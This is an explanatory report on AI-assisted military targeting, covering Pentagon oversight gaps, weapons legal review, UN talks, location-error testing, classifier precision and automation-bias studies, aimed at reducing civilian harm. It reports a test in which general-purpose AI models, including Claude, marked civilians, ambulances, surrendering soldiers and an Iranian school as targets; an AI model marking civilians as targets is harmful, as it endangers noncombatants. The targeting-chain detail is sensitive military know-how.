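GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, each about one AI project. These projects made up fewer than 3 percent of the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February 2026. They included automatic target recognition. According to the Russian newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty*, they also included sensors that would let an infantry fighting vehicle detect and track enemy drones, and software that finds military objects in satellite images and video. The software could easily serve as the first half of a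 relay system.

Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be the most encouraging of the three figures, since a team that looks for risks ought to find some.

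The Responsible AI Division, which should help these teams, had only three of its ten posts filled in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan remained unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that shares advice among the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing. It had done neither by 22 October.

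GAO selected the ten projects, some were at an early stage, and officials were describing their own work, so the survey can't show how many of the 378 uses have the same weaknesses. But its findings are reason enough that a reviewer should not assume a team has followed the tenets just because they exist. Someone should name the person who will monitor the relay system once it is in use, because in three of the ten projects the responsible official did not know whether anyone would do this.

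### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies before the rules on particular attacks do. It requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Britain has ratified the protocol, so the obligation covers weapons connected through ASGARD.

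The word "method" matters most for an unarmed drone, because a drone that only takes pictures isn't a weapon and a state could reasonably decline to review it as one. A method of warfare is a way of fighting, and firing on positions that software has chosen and labelled is arguably a new one, even if the guns are decades old. States disagree about how broadly the article applies, and they carry out the reviews themselves, usually in private. A cautious state would review the drone, the software and the gun together, in the arrangement it plans to use.

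Such a review depends on an accurate description of the system. If lawyers are told the gun's accuracy but not the drone's error rate, they may conclude that the force can aim at military targets when it can only hit the coordinates it receives. Software updates are also a problem because retraining can change which vehicles the drone reports. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when changes to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms or intended targets take it outside the earlier approval. A similar rule would be sensible for Article 36 reviews of relay systems.

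The United States is moving towards lighter review of counter-drone sensors. A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 calls for lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Non-weapon systems, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lighter review is reasonable for a microphone used to warn soldiers to take cover, but riskier for one that sends a position to an automatic gun. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that the Pentagon had reissued the memorandum by 10 November, so reviewers should work from the corrected text.

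### The UN talks

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Under the expert group's June 2026 draft, an unarmed drone and a gun could count as one weapon if they are "functionally integrated", unless people choose the specific target.

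Before the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026, the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should bind states, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November with a mandate to develop an instrument over the next two years. The expert group can recommend that it become a binding protocol, but the mandate doesn't require this.

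A majority of countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations also rejected the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". The treaty's members decide by consensus, which strengthens the opponents' position. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

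For now, a reviewer can use the draft definition to identify a system whose status is unclear, but can't treat it as law. Existing humanitarian law applies whatever the talks produce.

### Rules for software that recommends targets

An instrument limited to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves would not cover decision support systems. Governments that want international rules for these systems have three main options.

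States could widen the Geneva talks to include decision-support systems. This would reduce the incentive to avoid the rules by adding a person who approves everything, and it would let negotiators consider the drone that locates a target together with the gun that fires at it. But after more than ten years, negotiators have not agreed on rules for autonomous weapons alone, and a wider subject would give opponents more to object to.

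Separate talks on decision support could focus on what matters most when a person makes the final decision, such as the evidence on the screen, the time available and the operator's training. But neither set of rules might cover a system that can switch between requiring approval and firing automatically. The third option is to include these systems in broader discussions of military AI, which can also cover software for intelligence and planning. Those discussions would probably be the easiest to start, but a general statement about responsible use would do little to help an officer who sees only a symbol and a score.

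Governments can combine these options. Whichever forum they choose, the most useful rule for relay systems would cover target information all the way from the sensor to the weapon, so that someone is still responsible for checking it after one machine passes it to another.

### Selling unarmed drones abroad

Export controls use yet another set of criteria. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries, sorts drones mainly by range and payload. Its strictest category includes reconnaissance drones, armed or not, that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Since 2020 the United States has treated many slower drones in that category more leniently.

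A small drone that automatically picks out targets for artillery may face lighter missile export controls than a large one that only makes maps. National export laws can still restrict its cameras, laser markers or software. Directive 3000.09 requires security and disclosure checks for foreign sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but this requirement does not cover an unarmed drone sold alone. The buyer can later connect the drone to a gun, so an export licence is poor evidence that anyone has reviewed the two together.

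### The four arrangements under each rule

The table applies the 2023 directive, Article 36 and the June 2026 UN draft to an attack like the one in the worked example. It uses the better reading of the directive, which treats a drone and a gun as one system when the drone's report can make the gun fire.

| Arrangement | Directive 3000.09 | Article 36 | UN draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sends the location | The drone is excluded; no senior approval | The gun needs review when new; the drone usually does not | Outside, because people choose the target |
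| The machine sends, a person approves | The drone is excluded; no senior approval if the officer selects the target | A good case for reviewing the whole arrangement as a new method | Probably outside, but open to dispute if the officer only confirms the software's choice |
| The machine sends, a person may veto | The pair is autonomous and needs senior approval | The pair needs review | Inside if the two are functionally integrated |
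| The machine sends to a weapon that fires by itself | The pair is autonomous and needs senior approval | The pair needs review | Inside if the two are functionally integrated and nobody chose the specific target |

Because an officer approved the strike on the lorry, the 2023 directive did not require any senior official to examine the drone's label, its threshold or the officer's screen before the army used them. If the army replaced the officer's approval with a veto, commanders would need specific approval first, even if the drone, the gun and the error about the pipes were the same.

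## Testing the location data before anyone acts on it

In the worked example, the drone sent the lorry's correct position, but the strike still killed two farm workers because the label was wrong. A relayed location can have the wrong position, time or identity, or it can omit information. These faults show up in different tests, so a reviewer who has seen evidence about only one knows little about the others.

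### Errors in position

A drone usually calculates a target's location from its own position, its camera's direction and the distance to the target. An error in any of these shifts the result. If the camera's direction is off by one degree, the reported position of a lorry 3 km away shifts by about 52 metres, which could place it on a nearby house.

The reviewer should ask for trials that compare reported positions with surveyed points, at the heights and distances the army plans to use. A constant shift in one direction suggests a misaligned camera or two maps with different reference systems, while a wide scatter suggests noisy measurements. The largest errors matter more than the average error, which barely changes when one report in fifty is off by 300 metres.

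Some of the largest position errors come from handling coordinates rather than measuring them. On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on American special forces and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, an air force controller had worked out the position of Taliban fighters across a river and then changed the batteries in his GPS receiver. After a battery change, the receiver automatically displayed its own location. He did not re-enter the target's coordinates, so he radioed his own position to the bomber.

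StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) adds that the controller had first worked out the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets, then recalculated it in the decimal degrees the Air Force wanted. If so, he had just seen the same position written in two ways, which may be why unfamiliar numbers didn't alarm him.

Unnamed defence officials gave this explanation while the military was still investigating. The bomb killed three Americans. The *Defense Department Report, December 5* lists five Afghan dead, but local fighters and officials told the Los Angeles Times that about 25 Afghans died. The bomb also wounded Hamid Karzai, whom the Americans were protecting and who became Afghanistan's interim leader that day.

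The bomb apparently worked as designed. In tests in 1998 and 1999, half of these bombs fell within 9.6 metres of the target, according to the Associated Press' *Deadly accident shows ‘smart bomb’ isn’t perfect* (2001). But even an accurate bomb can't correct the coordinates it receives. Software could have caught this mistake by comparing the target's position with the sender's and asking for confirmation when they matched. A reviewer can test a relay drone for the same fault by cutting its power or satellite signal halfway through a report and checking which position it sends when it recovers.

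### Errors in time

A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) is 900 metres away after 90 seconds, more than 90 times the weapon error of 9.6 metres. Halving the delay would remove 450 metres of error, while improving the sensor would hardly help. If nobody knows which way the vehicle went, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2.5 square kilometres.

The farm lorry was parked, so it did not move in the seven minutes between detection and firing. Had it been driving at 10 metres a second, it would have been 4.2 km away, and the shells would have hit whatever was then beside the barn. Delay can also matter when the target stays still, because people may arrive after the drone detects it. Records can stay out of date for years, as reportedly happened before the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s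 AI targeting push*, 2026).

To detect delay in the location data, the reviewer needs to know when the sensor measured the position, which can be long before the message arrived. A trial log should give the time of each handover, using synchronized clocks, and should include the slowest messages. A good test is to drive a vehicle with its own GPS recorder beneath the drone. If the reported positions trail behind the vehicle, and trail further behind when it speeds up, the cause is delay. A misaligned camera would also shift the positions of parked vehicles.

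The reviewer should also check whether the symbol for a report nobody has acted on fades or shows its age on the shared map. If it does neither, an officer may mistake an hour-old position for a current one.

### Errors in identity

In an identity error, the location is right but the object there is misidentified. These errors are common partly because detecting an object is much easier than identifying it. According to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2014), one pair of electronic military binoculars can detect a vehicle at 8,600 metres but identify it only within 1,700. Between those distances, the user can see a vehicle but has to guess what kind it is.

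Developers often describe a classifier by its detection rate, the share of real targets it reports, and its *false alarm rate*, the share of other objects it wrongly reports as targets. An approving officer needs to know its *precision*, the share of reported targets that are real. Some papers instead give the *false discovery rate*, which is one minus precision. It is easily confused with the false alarm rate, but the two can have very different values. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) defines the false alarm rate, while *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection* (2026) uses the false discovery rate.

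Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass beneath a drone and 10 of them are military. The classifier detects 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

- Military vehicles reported: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- Civilian vehicles reported: 0.02 × 990 = 19.8
- All reports: 9.5 + 19.8 = 29.3
- Precision: 9.5 ÷ 29.3 = 32 percent

About two reports in three are wrong, even though the false alarm rate is only 2 percent. The classifier labels 98 percent of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy. A broken classifier that never reported anything would be 99 percent accurate.

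A classifier's precision depends heavily on how common real targets are, so the table compares the same classifier in three areas. The last column adds a second check that has the same two rates and makes mistakes independently of the first.

| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Reports | Share that are real | Share that are real after an independent second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 5% | 69% |
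| 10 | 29 | 32% | 96% |
| 100 | 113 | 84% | Over 99% |

If half the vehicles in a developer's test were military, the precision would be 98 percent. The developer could honestly report that number, but it would be useless for a farming district. The reviewer should therefore ask for a trial over ordinary traffic, with someone on the ground who knows what each reported vehicle was. The trial should also examine a sample of the vehicles the software did not report, since precision doesn't measure missed targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

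### Published error rates

Public figures for military image recognition rarely include both of the rates that this calculation needs. The best-known come from Pentagon data on Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeats. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Image recognition has advanced quickly since then. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, gives an earlier figure of about 80 percent for people, vehicles and types of building, a week into Maven's first combat trials. The later, lower figure doesn't show that Maven got worse, because the images and tasks may have been different. Neither source's figures include a false alarm rate, so they can't be used to calculate precision.

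The most carefully described recent test is in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran eight families of publicly available detection models on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway, showing tanks, armoured carriers, civilian cars and people. None of the models could have been trained on these frames, because only project members had them. The researchers tested each model without changes, and again after extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities.

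Each model's score was its *average precision*, which combines precision and detection rate across all possible alert thresholds. In the main comparison, a detection counted only if the area shared by the model's box and the correct box was at least half of the total area the two covered. The best overall score was 29.3 percent, and the best for aerial images was 27.1 percent. No model reached 10 percent on a stricter version of the score for small objects seen from the air.

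Average precision also falls when a model misses objects or draws its boxes badly, so these scores don't mean that 71 percent of reports would be wrong. Some models lost marks for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter to a crew looking for tanks. A model trained on military images would also probably do better. But the test was too easy in one important respect, because it put all vehicles in one class. A model got full credit for finding a lorry without having to distinguish it from a rocket launcher.

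Very high scores need just as much examination. The standard radar benchmark, MSTAR, contains images of military vehicles and a few other objects. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* finds that recent methods have come close to the maximum score on such benchmarks. But a table in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) shows how little the usual test images differ from the training images. The radar looked down at 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images, and both sets show the same individual vehicles. The T-72 tank with serial number A64, for example, appears in 299 training images and 274 test images. Every test image shows one of the 11 objects from training, so the test doesn't show how the software would handle an unfamiliar farm lorry.

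A US Army exercise in November 2025 had a similar weakness. *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* (Edwards, 2025) describes how soldiers spent a week training software to recognise the wrecked vehicles on a firing range. When the software then labelled a wreck as a tank, the label generated a fire mission. The exercise tested the connection to the guns, but software trained on one range's wrecks may not recognise tanks elsewhere. The label "tank" can also be correct for something nobody needs to attack, such as a wreck.

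Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models by asking them to mark targets in drone scenes, most of them computer-generated, and in real satellite images. In the drone scenes, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. The satellite images, from 2024 and 2025, showed the school in Minab, which a wall had separated from a military compound for years. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*.

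IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that the researchers counted a trial if the model's box covered the school or a point it marked fell inside the building's outline. A loose box around the whole compound might therefore have counted. Vals AI also states that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy. Anthropic responded, in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, that the test assessed Claude's image recognition and not its competence in any real military operation. But a relay system would depend on image recognition, so the result should worry anyone who plans to build such a model into one.

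### When a second check is independent

An independent second check improves precision because it rejects almost all of the first check's false alarms. It passes 95 percent of the 9.5 military vehicles that the first check reported, or about 9.0, and 2 percent of the 19.8 civilian vehicles, or about 0.4. Precision rises from 32 to 96 percent, but the two checks together miss about one military vehicle in ten, compared with one in twenty for the first check alone.

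Running the same classifier twice on the same image returns the same 29 reports, so the precision stays at 32 percent. Most real second checks fall between this and a fully independent check. If the second check passes 95 percent of the real targets but repeats a tenth of the first check's false alarms, the precision is 82 percent. If it repeats half of them, the precision is 48 percent. The most useful test is therefore to show the second sensor the vehicles that the first one got wrong and count how many it also gets wrong, because its error rate on ordinary vehicles doesn't measure how often it repeats the first sensor's mistakes.

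A second sensor sent to check a reported target may wrongly confirm it for several reasons. Irrigation pipes that look like launch tubes to one overhead camera will probably look the same to another, especially if both classifiers learned from the same images. The first report can also make the second sensor more likely to raise an alert, for example if its designers lowered the alert threshold around reported targets. A person who expects a rocket launcher may also be quicker to see one. If the first vehicle has driven away, the second sensor may find a different vehicle nearby and appear to confirm the report.

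A cued sensor can still be useful if it observes something the first one couldn't. A view from the side, for example, might show that the pipes are open at both ends. The second sensor needs the location but not the first one's label, so designers can hide that label until the second check has produced its own. A check by another company's model may also help, but the reviewer has to test whether it does. Știrile ProTV reports that OpenAI's models never marked the Minab school in the ordinary version of the satellite test, but marked it in 28 to 41 percent of trials when the researchers described the task differently.

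Confirming that a vehicle exists does not confirm who is in it. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. The attack killed two of them and blew off the third man's right arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. On Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but a second camera that only detected it again would have added no evidence about the men inside.

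### What the location omits

A report can give a target's correct position, time and identity and still lead to civilian deaths, because coordinates don't show who else is nearby. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, died in February 2024 when American forces struck a parked car a few metres from him, his brother told Airwars. Even if the car was correctly identified, its coordinates would not have shown that he was there. A senior US official later said that AI had helped identify targets for that series of strikes, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

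Sensors make this fault more likely because people are smaller than vehicles. The binoculars can detect a vehicle at 8,600 metres but a person only at 5,000, so beyond 5,000 metres they can show a vehicle but not the people around it. Liezenga and colleagues likewise found poor scores for small objects. An overhead camera cannot see through the roof of a barn, and a camera zoomed in on a lorry may leave the farmhouse out of the picture.

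The reviewer should ask how wide an area the sensor searched, for how long, and whether its software is set up to detect people. In a trial, volunteers can stand beside vehicles, under trees and inside buildings while someone counts how many reports mention them. When the system has not searched for civilians, the officer often sees only an empty field on the screen, which could also mean that a ten-minute search found none.

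### What gets lost in the message

Even when the drone has good information, its message may not include it. A message with only coordinates takes a few dozen characters and can be sent over almost any radio, which is an advantage when the enemy is jamming. But the receiver then can't notice most of the faults above.

| Missing from the message | What the receiver can't tell |
|---|---|
| Time of measurement | Whether a moving vehicle is likely to be 10 metres away or 900 |
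| Estimated position error | Whether the coordinates pick out the lorry or only the farmyard |
| Image | Whether the "launch tubes" are pipes |
| Confidence score | Whether the report barely passed the alert threshold |
| Original source | Whether two reports on the map come from two sensors or one |
| Area searched for people | Whether anyone looked for civilians |

The doubts of the people who watched the video can be lost in the same way. In December 2011, an unarmed American Predator detected a group crossing a mountain pass on the border between Turkey and Iraq, and analysts judged them to be potential Kurdish fighters. The US military passed the information to Turkey, whose aircraft then killed 34 civilians, Holland Michel reports. A set of coordinates alone would not show that the analysts had called the group only "potential" fighters.

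A high confidence score may mean very little, so it can't replace the image. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force classifier that was right about 25 percent of the time but gave confidence scores of 90 percent. Its developers had trained it on a single missile seen at an angle, but in the test it had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*.

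The reviewer should ask the developer to group past reports by the score the software gave them and show what share of each group was correct. The test should use images from the area and viewing angle the army expects. If only 30 percent of reports with scores near 0.86 were correct, the officer's screen should show 30 percent. Without this check, a farm lorry's score of 0.86 means only that the software ranked it above a vehicle that scored 0.81.

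## Placing human checks that can stop a wrong strike

Even a well-tested drone sends some false reports, so people further along the chain need a way to catch them. Adding people is not enough, because a second approving officer looking at the same screen would not have saved the two farm workers.

### What a check needs

To stop a wrong strike, a person needs independent information, time, competence and the authority to refuse. A check that lacks any one of these can fail completely, however good the others are.

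Information is independent if it could show that the software is wrong. The symbol, label and score on the approving officer's screen all came from one classification, so none of them could reveal a mistake in it. The drone's video would have been much better evidence, even though the software had analysed it too, because a person watching it might have seen the pipes.

At 80 reports an hour, an officer who does nothing else has 45 seconds for each. In that time the officer has to open the video, find the vehicle, decide what it is, look for people nearby and check the age of the position. If this takes 90 seconds, the army needs two officers or half as many reports. Even at 45 seconds each, if ten reports arrive together, the tenth waits almost seven minutes before anyone looks at it, by which time a moving vehicle has gone.

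A competent officer can tell a rocket launcher from a loaded farm lorry and knows how often the software confuses them. Someone who has seen only the software's successes will find it hard to doubt its next report.

An officer's authority to refuse a strike depends partly on what happens after the refusal. If an officer refuses a strike on a lorry but its symbol stays on the shared map, another battery's officer may approve the strike five minutes later, so the refusal should stay attached to the target report. Officers will also approve more strikes if their superiors demand an explanation for every refusal but not for approvals.

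Small differences in how people check have large effects. In the earlier precision calculation, the drone sent about 20 false reports and 9.5 real ones for every 1,000 vehicles. An officer who rejects 70 percent of the false reports lets 6 through, while one who rejects 10 percent lets 18 through. But a high rejection rate doesn't prove that an officer is checking well, as the last row of the table shows.

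| What the officer does | False reports approved | Real targets approved | Share of approvals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 | 9.5 | 32% |
| Rejects 10% of false reports and no real ones | 18 | 9.5 | 35% |
| Rejects 70% of false reports and 10% of real ones | 6 | 8.6 | 59% |
| Rejects 70% of all reports at random | 6 | 2.9 | 32% |

An officer who rejects reports at random approves fewer wrong strikes only because they approve fewer strikes overall. To tell this officer from a careful one, a reviewer can run an exercise that mixes known false reports with real ones, without telling the officers which are which, and count how many of each kind each officer approves. The exercise should run at the expected wartime pace and last for hours, because a fresh officer with three reports will probably do better than a tired one with 80.

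### Four places for a check

People can check a relay system when they set the search area and alert threshold, when they send a location, when they approve a strike and when they fire. A person can know different things at each point.

| Place | Best information available | Usual time | Errors a person can catch | Errors a person will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search area and threshold | Test results, and where civilians live and work | Hours or days | An area full of farm traffic; more reports than the staff can examine | Anything about one particular vehicle |
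| Sending the location | Live video | Minutes, or less with several drones | A wrong label; people nearby | Conflicts with intelligence the drone crew doesn't have |
| Approving the strike | Other intelligence, positions of friendly troops, and any image in the message | Seconds to minutes | A strike that conflicts with other evidence or would harm too many civilians | A wrong label, if no image arrives |
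| Firing | Coordinates, the order and the age of the report | Seconds | An old position; coordinates that match friendly troops | A wrong label |

The commander who sets the threshold has the most time to decide but the least information about any one vehicle. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have excluded the farm lorry, which scored 0.86, but also every real launcher that scored between 0.80 and 0.90. The commander can also exclude farmyards from automatic reporting, or limit the number of reports to what the officers can examine. People later in the chain can't easily fix the problem of too many reports, so the commander's choices largely determine how much time they have to check each one.

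The drone supervisor has the best chance of noticing a wrong label. In the example, the software sent the report while the supervisor was watching another drone's video. The drone made only six reports that day, so there was plenty of time to hold each one until the supervisor had looked at the vehicle, but the army had arranged the work so that nobody made this check.

An approving officer can judge the strike as a whole better than the drone crew, who may not know that friendly troops have just moved into a barn marked as a target. But the officer needs at least a still image to question the target's label. If two people approve a strike from the same image, their approvals aren't independent checks.

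The battery commander is the last person who can stop the shells, so a check at the battery is attractive, but the commander is also a natural person to blame for a wrong strike. The crew can't tell from coordinates that a target is a farm lorry, but software can help with simple checks, such as holding any report that is more than two minutes old or that gives the sender's own position as the target.

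### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the units' habit of relying on automatic settings made the accidents more likely. The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to follow it. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the output of their Aegis system, which, by one account, had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

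*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

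The rate at which participants changed their answers after AI advice rose and then fell with their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent at the peak and 16 percent for those with the most. People who know a little about AI may therefore be the most easily swayed, so short training courses could make people more susceptible. But these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure influence rather than error. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25 percent of the time.

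There is much less evidence from military personnel. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and describes the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets were compared with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to get the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of cases, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians.

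Those percentages make both groups look better than they were because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. An approving officer who accepted false reports at the cadets' rate would let through fewer than 2 of the 20.

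That hope is too optimistic for several reasons. The participants had a picture of the aircraft and gave their own answer before they heard the AI's, while the officer in the example had no picture and saw the label first. The cadets faced no enemy and had no other work. They were also volunteers, and just under half of those invited took part. The civilians were right in only 52 percent of the practice rounds, barely better than chance, compared with 77 percent for the cadets. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow a well-tested AI, so some of the behavior classed as bias may have been sensible. A gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the experiment can't show whether military training caused it.

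The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of cases and civilians in 45.1 percent, which would mean that military education does not reduce algorithm aversion. The cadet figure is doubtful because the analysis was supposed to include only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to change the answer. The analysis contains 516 rounds, and the cadets would have had only about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind (236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions). Cadets probably rejected useful corrections much less often than the study reports.

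Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they learned that an adviser, whether AI or human, had finished extensive testing as when they learned that testing was still under way. Testing status made little difference to the comparison group of young civilians. The cadets' response supports designing systems to show officers the measured accuracy of past reports instead of the software's raw score.

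The experiments tested only errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. They did not test errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when an officer never looks for a launcher the drone missed. Better software may not reduce either kind of error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. An army that halves its drone's false alarms should therefore test its officers again.

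### Measuring the human share of a decision

A force can say that a person makes every decision even if that person always does what the machine recommends. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to measure how much the person contributes. Their formula is:

**Human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)**

X is the person's action, such as "attack" or "don't attack", and Y is the machine's classification, such as "military" or "civilian". H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X) is calculated by multiplying the probability of each action by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding the results and reversing the sign. Entropy is 1 bit when two possible actions are equally likely and 0 when one action is certain. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the person's action once an observer knows the machine's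 classification.

If the person always follows the machine, an observer who knows the classification also knows the action. Each action then has a probability of 1 or 0, so H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the action once the classification is known, is zero. The human share is therefore also zero, even if the person signed every order. The table assumes that the machine classifies half of all vehicles as military.

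| What the person does | H(X\|Y) | H(X) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Departs from the machine one time in ten, equally often in each direction | 0.47 | 1 | 47% |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The measure's main limitation, shown in the last row, is that it captures how much a person affects the outcome but not whether the effect is good. Someone who decides by tossing a coin affects the outcome but protects nobody. The measure also concerns causal responsibility, which differs from blame. A reviewer who uses it should include the vehicles that the drone didn't report, because if an officer sees only vehicles labelled military and approves them all, the officer's decisions never vary, so H(X) is zero as well and the formula is undefined.

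Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students in Tel Aviv, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it came from a group of mostly short, intact items or mostly long, defective ones. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified the item. Half of the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. All of them worked with both a weak machine, which classified 69 percent of items correctly, and an accurate one, which classified 87 percent correctly. The predicted share assumes that people make the best possible use of the machine.

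| Student's own ability | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

Three of the four predictions were fairly close. The exception was the group with a hard task and an accurate machine, whose members intervened far more than they should have. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangle and always following the light. A person who adds little information can make the results worse by interfering, so an army can't fix a weak check by ordering its officers to reject more reports.

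These students had the rectangle, but the approving officer in the lorry example had only the machine's output. The officer could have increased the human share only by guessing or by using evidence from somewhere else. Sending the officer a picture would increase that share usefully, because the officer's decisions to depart from the machine's output would then depend on what was actually beside the barn.

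### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation that a human check was too brief to work concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the system in April 2024 in an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to +972, six Israeli intelligence officers said the army used Lavender to generate tens of thousands of human targets. A tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" then enabled the army to attack them at home.

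One officer quoted in Longreads (2024) said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that it was male. Fortune (2024) reports that the same investigation described a list of 37,000 people with an accuracy of 90 percent. If both figures are right, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people, and checking for men would have removed only the women among them. The sources were anonymous, and nobody outside the military could verify these figures.

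The IDF, Israel's military, rejected the account. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It denies using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. Under its directives, analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definition, and staff must separately assess the expected harm to civilians.

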